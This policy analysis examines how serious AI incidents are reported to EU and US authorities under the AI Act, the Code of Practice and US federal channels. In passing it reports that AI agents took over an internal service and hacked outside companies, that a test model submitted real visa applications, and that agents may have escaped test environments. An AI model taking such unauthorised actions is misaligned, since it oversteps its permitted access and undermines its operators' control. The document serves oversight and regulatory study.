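The initial report must cover seven points, as far as the provider knows them:

- the dates on which the incident started and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the evidence of the model's role;
- what the provider has done or intends to do;
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

If the provider lacks some of this information, it notes the gap and files anyway. The EU's list is far more useful to a responder than California's four items. Its last item is particularly valuable because the provider's engineers may be the only people who know, for example, that other hospitals should change a certain password tonight. The list doesn't include which authorities the provider has already warned or the phone number of an engineer who can answer questions, but a sensible provider would add both.

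While an incident remains unresolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolution, it must send a final report that adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, such as data on near misses. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has acted to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. Four weeks is a long time for a responder to wait. If an agent moved from one power company to another ten days after the initial report, the provider might have to file a new report on the second attack, but the Code allows it to group similar incidents that occur within the reporting timelines.

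The Commission published a template for these reports on November 4, 2025, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, suggests that the template lacks a field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Someone sorting a queue of reports would want to know at once which ones were new.

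The Commission has also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal compares this to data breach notices under EU privacy law, which do not automatically lead to penalties. The reassurance should encourage reporting, but it is not a promise that reports will not be used as evidence.

### Who has signed, and what binds the rest

The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the reporting deadlines. Many of the other signatories are smaller companies that may never train a model with systemic risk, so Commitment 9 matters in practice to perhaps a third of the signatories.

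Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have not signed the Code. Article 55 still binds them if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider outside the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means. However, they have no fixed deadline for reporting. If Meta reported a death after 12 days, the AI Office would have to show that the delay was undue, whereas a signatory would have missed a deadline it had agreed to. The Code's five-day category does not bind Meta either, so Meta could more easily argue that the Act does not cover a theft of weights with no known victim.

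A signatory that misses a deadline does not automatically break the law, because the Code is voluntary. But it could no longer cite the Code as evidence of compliance and would have to show in some other way that it had reported without undue delay. The Commission warns in its guidelines that non-signatories should expect more requests for information (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

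For developers that publish their weights, the bigger obstacle is that they may not know an incident involved their model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can run a copy on their own computers. If someone used a private copy to attack a port in Rotterdam, Moonshot might never learn that its model was involved, and no reporting deadline would start.

### Who reads a report

CNECT A3, the AI Safety unit in the Commission's digital department, is the most likely reader of these reports. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. That is a large specialist staff by the standards of US states. But the same people have to assess companies' safety measures, test models and prepare enforcement, so few can work only on incident reports.

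Members of the European Parliament from several political groups wrote to the Commission in May that the AI Office's resources did not appear to match its expected tasks. A group of AI experts wants 100 staff in the AI Safety unit, a number that artificialintelligenceact.eu endorses, and the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

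The Commission expresses more confidence. Its help desk for the Act says the AI Office has established the structures and skills it needs to use its enforcement powers. In August the Commission added that the Office could draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Outside experts would help the Office understand an unusual report, though probably not at short notice.

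It is unclear whether anyone at the AI Office is on duty at night or at weekends. Under the Code, a provider can meet every deadline by sending a document, without phoning anyone. In the July breach, OpenAI discovered on Sunday, July 5 that its agents had taken control of an internal software service. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, which is debatable, the report was due by Friday, July 10. The agents began to compromise Hugging Face on Saturday, July 11. A report filed on Friday evening could have helped only if somebody had read it that night and phoned OpenAI to ask whether the hacking tests were still running.

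The AI Office also runs three online channels for others to report violations of the Act: a complaint tool for the public, a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. An engineer with an urgent warning could use the whistleblower tool, but would do better to phone a responder as well.

### Passing a report to someone who can respond

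Article 55 specifies where the provider sends its report but does not require the AI Office to forward it. Other parts of the Act require some sharing. Under Article 75, if a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for help, and the Office must supply the relevant information within 30 days. This is useful for an investigation, but 30 days is far too long in an emergency.

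Several European bodies could contribute to a response.

| Body | What it could contribute | Another way it might hear of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| National authorities under the AI Act | Investigate or restrict an AI product in their own country | The provider reports to them "as appropriate" |
| The network of national cyber response teams (CSIRTs) | Help victims contain an intrusion and warn similar organisations | Victims in sectors such as energy and health report to their national team or authority |
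| ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency | Technical advice and coordination between countries | National cyber authorities inform it of some cross-border incidents |
| Europol, the EU police agency | Connect cases in different countries and support national police; it cannot arrest anyone itself | National police share the case |
| The Emergency Response Coordination Centre (ERCC) | Arrange experts and equipment from other countries, day and night | A national government asks it for help |

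For cyberattacks, the routes in the last column may well be faster than reporting to the AI Office. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, organisations in important sectors must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. If a model attacked a Dutch power company, the Dutch authorities should therefore know within a day of the company noticing, while the model's provider might have two or five days to report to the AI Office after realising its model was involved.

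But the power company would probably not know which model had attacked it or whom to ask to stop the model. The provider's report would contain that information, and the AI Office could help the national team most by passing on the model's name and an engineer's phone number. OpenAI and Hugging Face had the same problem in July, when each had half the evidence.

Victims of a biological incident can't give early warning, because the first patients may not fall ill until weeks after a model has helped someone make a pathogen. The AI Office might hold the only warning, and would need to find the right health authority itself. A sensible place to start would be the Emergency Response Coordination Centre (ERCC), which is part of the Commission and has staff on duty at all hours. The Commission also has an internal alert system, ARGUS, for crises that involve several departments. An AI report could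 presumably go out through ARGUS, provided the official who read it recognised a crisis.

Article 55 places providers' reports under the confidentiality rules in Article 78, which require the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code, public security and continuing investigations, among other things. But Article 78 also preserves their existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. An official could therefore tell a hospital which software flaw an agent was exploiting without handing over the provider's report or describing how the model works.

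But the official has to make this judgement in each case. A cautious one might ask the Commission's lawyers whether a model's name is commercially sensitive, especially if the model is unreleased. It would help to agree in advance on a short warning with nothing confidential in it, which a duty officer could send without legal advice. The warning might include the type of attack, the systems at risk and a contact at the provider, and the template could collect those facts in a separate box.

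### What the AI Office can make a provider do

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Christoph sets out its three main powers:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, with access through the provider's programming interface or to the source code, and appoint independent experts to help.
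- Article 93 lets it require a provider to comply with the rules, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company as large as Google's parent, Alphabet, the maximum would be more than €9 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

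The AI Office prefers to start with a technical compliance dialogue, in which its staff and the provider discuss problems informally. If that is not enough, it may use its formal powers. The Act also allows the Office to hold a more formal "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests access to a model or orders a measure. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

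A gradual approach suits a poor risk assessment better than an emergency, though the Office could skip some steps. The structured dialogues are optional, and an information request could set a short deadline. The Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. Article 93 doesn't set this condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, so the Commission could in principle take its most drastic measure first. But officials would want strong evidence before removing a model that thousands of European businesses use, and they would expect a court challenge.

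Evaluation could take the longest. The AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled during 2026 to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. This was before the Office could compel access, so getting it may be easier now.

The AI Office's response to the July breach gives some idea of how quickly it has acted so far. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office acted after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.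 The disclosure came 12 weeks after OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, though the Office may have sent the requests earlier. The immediate danger was over and the Office had little reason to hurry, so this is weak evidence of how fast it could move in a crisis.

Experience with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, supports the same conclusion. Christoph notes that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the relevant duties taking effect, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

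Even a fast order would have limited reach. Withdrawing a model from the EU market would not remove it from American servers or undo changes that an agent had already made at a power plant, and an unreleased prototype is not on the market at all. The threat of a large fine may be more useful in an emergency than the order itself, because it gives the provider a good reason to cooperate before the AI Office has drafted one.

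### What developers have reported so far

OpenAI told the AI Office about the July breach. On July 31 a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed it of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. In Anthropic's incident, a model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. If the official's account is right, the AI Office knew of OpenAI's breach by July 21, within about a day after OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers and well inside the five-day limit.

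Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts could be true if the Commission knew first and did not tell Parliament. The Commission had no emergency reason to tell Parliament, so this does not show that the AI Office would fail to alert a responder. But early knowledge in one EU institution evidently did not spread far.

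OpenAI also appears to have filed a formal report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says the Act may not have required it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues instead that the breach was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have also contested whether the Act covers such incidents at all.

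There are two reasons for doubt. First, the Act generally does not apply to testing a model before its release. GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently already on the market in July, but the more capable prototype, which was mainly responsible for the breach, was not. However, Recital 115 refers to incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and the Code covers a model's entire lifecycle. Second, the breach does not fit easily into the Act's four kinds of harm. Nobody was injured, and the theft of code and data might not amount to serious harm to property. The exposure of customers' datasets might count as an infringement of data protection obligations, depending on what the datasets contained.

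The case for a report is much easier to make under the Code, because OpenAI is a signatory and the attack on Hugging Face was plainly a serious cybersecurity breach. A company that had not signed the Code and was testing an unreleased model would have a stronger argument for not reporting.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems" after a site that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. But informal contact need not cover the seven points in an initial report or start the four-weekly updates. OpenAI may not have owed a report, since it is unclear how serious an incident has to be to require one.

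The AI Office has learned of more incidents than Cal OES has publicly acknowledged receiving reports of, probably in part because the EU's rules are broader. The informal dialogues may also contribute, since they give companies a familiar person to call. Replacing those calls with written reports would be a mistake, but the Office could ask for a report after each call.

### Alerts across borders

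The AI Office and Cal OES could each hold a report on the same dangerous model but be unable to exchange them easily. Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality, but Cal OES is an emergency agency and might not count as a regulator. In the other direction, SB 53 lists only American recipients for incident reports. An official at either agency could still phone the other with a general warning if they knew whom to contact.

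France has tried to improve this. At talks in Paris in October, about 50 heads of government, AI company leaders, researchers and others discussed the risks of advanced models. President Emmanuel Macron said afterwards that the participants had backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The Paris Call followed on November 9 (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Its opening acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

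*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have mechanisms for shutting models down, but the Call sets no deadlines. The French AI safety group CeSIA criticised it for lacking means of enforcement. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google still has reporting duties under the AI Act and the Code, so the AI Office should hear about its serious incidents, but Canada might not.

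A voluntary promise could still be useful if the signatories work out the details. For alerts, the most important details are who sends them, what they contain and who answers them at night. One simple step would be to give all six countries the kind of direct contacts that OpenAI promised Canadian police, which would not require a treaty or a new law.

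## Reports from hospitals, roads and other sectors, and whether they reach the model's developer

Many companies build products on a general-purpose model rented from a developer such as OpenAI or Google. When one of these products hurts someone, the report usually names the product and goes to the regulator for that kind of product, such as a medical device agency. The developer of the underlying model (the upstream provider) may never see the report, even if the fault lies in the model and hundreds of other products use it. This matters because the upstream provider can often fix such a fault for every customer at once.

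### What Article 73 requires

Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, and some AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 72 AI Act*.

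For most products, this is the authority that already checks them. A bank's AI normally comes under the financial supervisor, and AI used by the police often comes under the data protection authority. The latest dates for a report are:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement" that harms people's collective interests in several countries;
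- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious incidents.

The provider must report sooner if it has established that its system probably caused the harm, and it may send an incomplete report first. The start of the reporting period is less clear. Under Article 73, the period runs from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) mentions both the provider and the deployer in one passage, but only the provider in another. If a hospital noticed an injury on March 1 and told the software company on March 14, the company might have either two or fifteen days left to report it.

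The authority must take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a recall, within seven days of receiving the report. It must also notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not it has acted. As written, Article 73 is considerably stronger than the three US state laws, none of which gives the recipient a deadline for acting or requires it to pass on every report.

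The provider must investigate without delay. It must inform the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could obscure the cause, such as by overwriting logs. It does not have to wait for permission, so it could make an urgent repair as soon as it has emailed them. But the duty to inform the authorities first does not bind the upstream provider, which might update the model the next day without having heard of the incident. Investigators might then be unable to reproduce the error.

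### When the duty starts

Article 73 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, but it probably does not require anyone to report incidents yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept Article 73's start date but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply.

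According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the reporting duty starts on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Many products will remain outside the duty even then. The Act will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* explains that this exemption applies by type and model, so a company can keep selling new units of an old design. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include some used in public hospitals, have until August 2030 to comply.

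It is unclear whether replacing the general-purpose model inside a product counts as a significant design change. It probably should, since a new model can behave very differently. But a company that rents a model over the internet may not always know when the provider has changed it.

The guidance is also late. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by August 2, 2025. The Commission took comments on its September 2025 draft until that November, but does not appear to have published a final version. Its plans for 2026, reposted in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, included guidance on incident reporting and on the responsibilities of the different companies behind an AI product.

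The September draft has gaps that matter for linking reports. Its section on the Commission's own duties is one line: "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System".

### Products with their own reporting laws

Article 73 is much narrower where another EU law already requires similar reports. The table combines the Act's rules with the Commission's draft interpretation of them.

| Product | What the provider reports under Article 73 | Where reports of other harm go |
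|---|---|---|
| Hiring and education tools | All serious incidents | No separate route in most cases |
| Lifts and toys | All serious incidents | Possibly a second report under the product's own law |
| Medical devices | Only infringements of fundamental rights obligations | The national medical device authority |
| AI that helps run power, water, gas or road traffic | Only infringements of fundamental rights obligations, according to the draft | National cybersecurity or infrastructure authorities |
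| Credit scoring and insurance pricing by financial firms | Only infringements of fundamental rights obligations, according to the draft | The financial supervisor |
| Cars, aircraft, ships and machinery | Nothing | The regulator for that product |

Since the amendments in July, machinery also belongs in the last row of the table. The amendments require the Commission to add requirements reflecting Article 73 to the machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

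The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) welcomes the narrower duty because it avoids redundant paperwork. A hospital software company that already reports injuries to a device regulator has little reason to send the same facts to a second office, and the device regulator knows more about patient safety. But the reports still required under Article 73 contain little information about physical harm. For example, if an AI system that rations electricity kept cutting off poorer districts, its provider would report discrimination under Article 73, but a mistaken blackout of the whole city would be reported to other authorities under other laws.

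The draft also seems to apply the narrower reporting duty to infrastructure more widely than the Act does. Article 73 narrows the duty for *providers* that are subject to an equivalent reporting law, but the EU's cybersecurity and infrastructure laws mostly bind the operator, such as a power company. A small firm that sells the power company its AI software might have no equivalent duty, in which case the Act would still require it to report in full. Under the draft, the power company could be the only one to report a blackout, and it may not know that the AI was at fault.

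The draft also seems to contradict itself on this point. Under an earlier passage, a severe disruption reported under the cybersecurity law also counts as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible and an AI system caused it. The final guidance needs to settle which reading is right.

### How a report could get back to the model's developer

Article 73 does not require an authority to tell the upstream provider about an incident, or to check whether other reports involve the same model. Three other sets of rules could help, but none fully makes up for these omissions.

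Under Article 25, a company that sells a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the supplier of any model inside it. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. In some cases where a customer turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes. The European Union's July amendments added fines for breaking these rules.

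Under these rules, information goes from the supplier to the product company. The rules don't require the product company to report incidents back, although the two could agree to this in their contract. A product company would often want to report an incident because it needs the model fixed, but it might keep quiet if it expected a legal dispute over who was to blame, or if the developer's terms forbade medical use. Article 25 is also among the postponed rules, so for now such agreements depend on commercial bargaining.

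Article 25 exempts free and open-source tools from the written agreement, but not general-purpose models. Such an agreement seems hard to arrange for open-weight models, because the developer may not know which companies have downloaded the model.

Under Article 75, a national authority can ask the AI Office for information about a model and should get it within 30 days. The authority must first make all appropriate efforts to get the information itself and must give reasons for its request, so it has to suspect the model already. Still, two requests about the same model would give the AI Office a good reason to look for a pattern.

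Under the July amendments, a company that builds both the model and the product reports serious incidents directly to the AI Office instead of to a national authority. Google would do this if it sold a hiring tool based on its own Gemini model, but another company that built a hiring tool on Gemini would report to the national authority. The AI Office therefore gets direct reports of incidents that the model's developer already knows about, but not of those the developer may need to be told about.

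Under the direct route, the AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the harm occurred. For example, a report of an incident in Portugal could go to the AI Office and then to Ireland. The direct route excludes medical devices and other regulated products, as well as AI used to run critical infrastructure.

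The Code of Practice comes closest to a rule on feedback to model developers. Its signatories agree to tell product companies and users about the available channels for reporting serious incidents, and to look for incidents in places such as news reports, social media and incident databases. These commitments are useful, but they bind only the model developers that have signed, so a hospital software company has no duty under the Code to use the channels.

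### Device and crash reports in the United States

US regulators have years of experience with reports about products that contain AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days, or within five working days if the manufacturer must act quickly to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device. The manufacturer normally gets these reports, so the information reliably gets as far as the company that made the product.

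The FDA's form has no dedicated field for a general AI model inside a device. Its "model number" field is for the model of the device itself. A manufacturer could name the AI model in the written description, but an analyst would have to search the text to find it.

Studies suggest that the descriptions in these reports are often too thin to identify the model responsible. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices with AI. They judged 108 (25%) to be potentially related to the AI, and could not tell for another 148 (34%) because the reports contained too little information. Even trained reviewers would have little chance of identifying the model responsible from those 148 reports.

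*More than algorithms* (Lyell and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 safety events reported to the FDA between 2015 and October 2021. Problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of them. Only 7% of events came mainly from how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to cause harm. These results are a reason not to blame the model too quickly. But they come from a period when most medical AI did one narrow job and few devices relied on a general model, so they show little about how often a shared model is at fault.

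The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has ordered companies that make or operate automated driving or advanced driver assistance systems to report crashes involving those systems. In 2025 the agency extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. The form has fields for the versions of the driving system, its hardware and its software, but companies have been able to keep these details out of the public data. It has no separate field for a general model from another company.

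The crash reports are nevertheless much better for spotting repeated faults. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's robotaxis after learning of 22 incidents, including collisions with gates and chains. A year later, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles. The agency could link the incidents fairly easily because they all involved the same company, which also controlled the software. Incidents are harder to link when they involve products from different companies that use the same model.

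In 2025 the FDA said it would explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models, another term for general-purpose models, on its public list of AI-enabled devices. If each tag gave the model's name and version, an analyst could look up the device named in an incident report and find out which model it used, without any change to the reporting form.

### Three hospitals and one model

Suppose that in early 2029 a developer retires an old version of its general model, and three medical software companies switch to the new one. Their products are all medical devices that read doctors' notes and suggest doses. The new version sometimes misses a decimal comma and reads "2,5 mg" as 25 mg. The developer's tests were mostly in English, which uses a decimal point, and did not reveal the fault.

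On March 5 a patient in Ghent receives ten times the intended dose and needs intensive care. The same thing happens on March 9 to a patient in Porto, who dies, and on March 14 to a patient in Kraków, who survives. Each hospital tells its software company on the day of the overdose.

The companies report under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which gives them 10 days to report a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health. Reports are due to the Belgian authority by March 15, the Portuguese authority by March 19 and the Polish authority by March 24. The companies probably would not have to report under Article 73, because a wrong dose is an injury and not an infringement of fundamental rights obligations.

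The Commission might still hear about the incidents. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify it of "any serious incident", and the limit for medical devices applies only to what providers report. An authority that learned of a death through the device rules could reasonably conclude that it must notify the Commission, but it could also conclude that only the device rules apply.

| Who might notice the common cause | What they would know by March 24 | How likely they are to notice |
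|---|---|---|
| Each hospital | Its own patient's case | Very unlikely |
| Each software company | Its own product's error, and that it recently changed models | It may well suspect the model, but would not know about the other companies |
| Each national device authority | One report about one product | Unlikely, unless the report names the model |
| The three device authorities together | Three reports about products from different companies | Possible, if someone compares the descriptions |
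| The AI Office | Possibly nothing | Unlikely, unless an authority asks for its help |
| The model's developer | Up to three customer complaints | Fairly likely, if all three complain and the same team reads the complaints |

The Medical Device Regulation requires national authorities to coordinate when there is a cluster of serious incidents in more than one country, but only if the incidents involve the same device, or the same type of device from one manufacturer. The regulation also requires the Commission and national governments to look for patterns in the EU's medical device database. An analyst who searched for tenfold dosing errors might find all three cases, then phone the companies and learn that they used the same model. That would take some luck, because dosing errors have many causes and also happen in hospitals that don't use AI.

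Suppose the Polish authority suspects the model, but the software company cannot explain the error and the developer does not answer. On April 10 the authority asks the AI Office for help under Article 75, and the Office has until May 10 to supply the information. In the meantime, the authority could order the Polish product off the market, but the products in Ghent and Porto might still be in use.

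The quickest solution is for one of the software companies to phone the developer on the day it learns of an error. The developer could restore the old version within hours and warn every other customer that handles doses, which would also protect a fourth hospital that had not yet had an accident. Once the developer knew that its model had probably contributed to a death, it would have its own duty to report to the AI Office, which could then alert the three national authorities.

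The outcome would be somewhat better if the products were hiring tools that rejected applicants from one ethnic group. All three companies would report under Article 73, and all three authorities would have to notify the Commission immediately. The Commission would have three notices about the same kind of error, but it could miss the connection if the notices didn't name the model or if different staff read them.

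### Naming the model in each report

The simplest improvement would be to add a field to every sector's form for the name and version of any general model in the product. Under the Code of Practice, a developer's report to the AI Office should already identify the model involved. The Commission could add the same field to the final template for high-risk systems, but the medical device form would need it too, because most reports of injured patients will be made on that form.

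Regulators could keep the model's name out of public databases if companies object that their choice of model is a trade secret, since regulators already handle confidential information of this kind. A company may not know the exact version it was using, so "unknown" should be an acceptable answer.

Several accidents could involve the same model and still have unrelated causes. If 40% of dosing products used one popular model, three unrelated accidents would all involve that model about 6% of the time. With hundreds of accidents a year, such coincidences would be common, so an analyst would also need to compare the types of error and when each product changed models. In the hospital example, three misplaced decimals soon after the same update would be strong evidence of a shared cause.

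Someone would also have to compare the reports and contact the developer. The AI Office is the obvious choice because it supervises the models and has the authority to demand answers from their developers. National authorities could send it a copy of any report that names a general model, and it could forward the technical details to the developer without identifying the patient or the hospital. The Office's small staff could not examine every report closely, but a simple automatic alert when several reports name the same version would take little effort.

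Product companies and developers could arrange much of this by contract before 2028. The contract could require the product company to tell the developer about any serious harm within a day, and require the developer to warn its other customers if the model appears to be at fault. Large hospital groups could insist on such a clause when they buy software, and they have more bargaining power than a small software company negotiating alone with OpenAI or Google.

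## The United States federal government as a recipient

No federal law or regulation in force in early December 2026 requires developers to report frontier AI incidents as such. The White House declared in October that disclosure was mandatory, but it announced no penalty for failing to disclose. Federal officials do hear about some incidents, either because a company volunteers the information or because an existing rule requires the victim of an attack to report it.

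### An obligation with no stated penalty

On September 29, the Trump administration announced an executive order on AI, which it calls "super intelligence", and a voluntary safety accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but no court could enforce it. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes commitments to internal oversight and independent audits but mentions no promise to report incidents.

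Anthropic told the State Department on October 8 that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications through a department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted it, as Hoefer recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). It filed one incomplete application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and found no damage to its systems.

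A day later, the Super Intelligence Force said AI companies must disclose incidents and repair any harm. Trump had formed this White House task force days earlier, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (CBS News, 2026). The task force called disclosure a national security obligation but named no means of enforcing it, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relays an Axios report.

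A task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies just by issuing a statement. Congress would have to pass a law, or an agency would have to make a rule under an existing law. A company that sells to the government or fears an investigation may still treat the statement as an order.

In mid-November, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reported that the task force had advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. If this is right, the administration has since softened its position, though voluntary reporting is hard to reconcile with October's obligation. Emergent is a software company with a news page, so this is fairly weak evidence.

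Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary who helps lead the task force, is designing a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on October 15. It has 120 days from that date, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

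The most detailed federal text on incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is also voluntary. It comes from NIST (the federal standards institute), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, and the ninth of its ten practices is "Notify Government". Hoefer describes channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies.

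The guidance covers much that SB 53 leaves out. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not they affect anyone outside. The takeover of an internal service by OpenAI's agents, which the company discovered on July 5, would almost certainly qualify. But the definition excludes actions that an attacker directs, so it would not cover the theft of a model's weights or a model helping a terrorist with a pathogen.

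The NSA's announcement of the guidance blurred this definition by describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" (NSA, 2026). A developer that read only the announcement might not report an agent that it stopped before it had any such impact.

The guidance asks each developer to set its own severity criteria and leaves to future work a common scoring system, which whoever receives the reports will need. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped test environments over the summer. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities as areas for future work.

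### Five possible recipients

| Agency | Authority | Most useful skill | Cover at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None over companies; it tests models by agreement | Judging what a model can do and why it misbehaved | No public emergency line |
| CISA | Advises victims and warns others; few powers over private companies | Securing networks and industrial control systems | An operations centre |
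| FBI | Investigates crimes; can search and seize with a court's approval | Tracing intruders and preserving evidence | An operations centre and agents on call |
| NSA | Protects national security systems and gathers foreign intelligence; no police powers | Cryptography and foreign hackers | Staff on duty, but not to take calls from the public |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demands documents and testimony; sues over unfair or deceptive practices | Consumer protection and data security | None for emergencies |

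**CAISI** is part of NIST, and the administration has renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It would probably understand a report about a model's behaviour better than any other civilian agency. It tests models before release alongside the NSA, under a voluntary arrangement set up by a June 2026 executive order. But no law requires anyone to report an incident to it, and it could not force a developer to act in response.

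Civilian federal agencies must already notify **CISA** of security incidents in their own systems, including systems that contractors run. Reporting by everyone else is voluntary, according to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*. If an AI agent broke into the Department of Labor's computers, the department would have to tell CISA, though it might not know that the intruder was an AI.

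That group should soon grow under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The act will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing they have occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. These requirements do not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule and sent it to the White House on October 1, 2026, where it was still awaiting approval on November 10.

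Unlike the state AI laws, CIRCIA sets a deadline for passing reports on. Once the rule applies, CISA will have 24 hours to make a report available to certain other federal agencies. Agencies that receive cyber incident reports directly will also have 24 hours to share them with CISA.

But CIRCIA applies to companies that suffer attacks. Under the rule CISA proposed in 2024, a large AI developer might well have to report an intrusion into its own network, but not that its model had broken into someone else's. If Hugging Face was covered, it would have reported the July breach as the work of an unknown intruder. OpenAI would not have had to report anything, so CISA would again have had only half the evidence.

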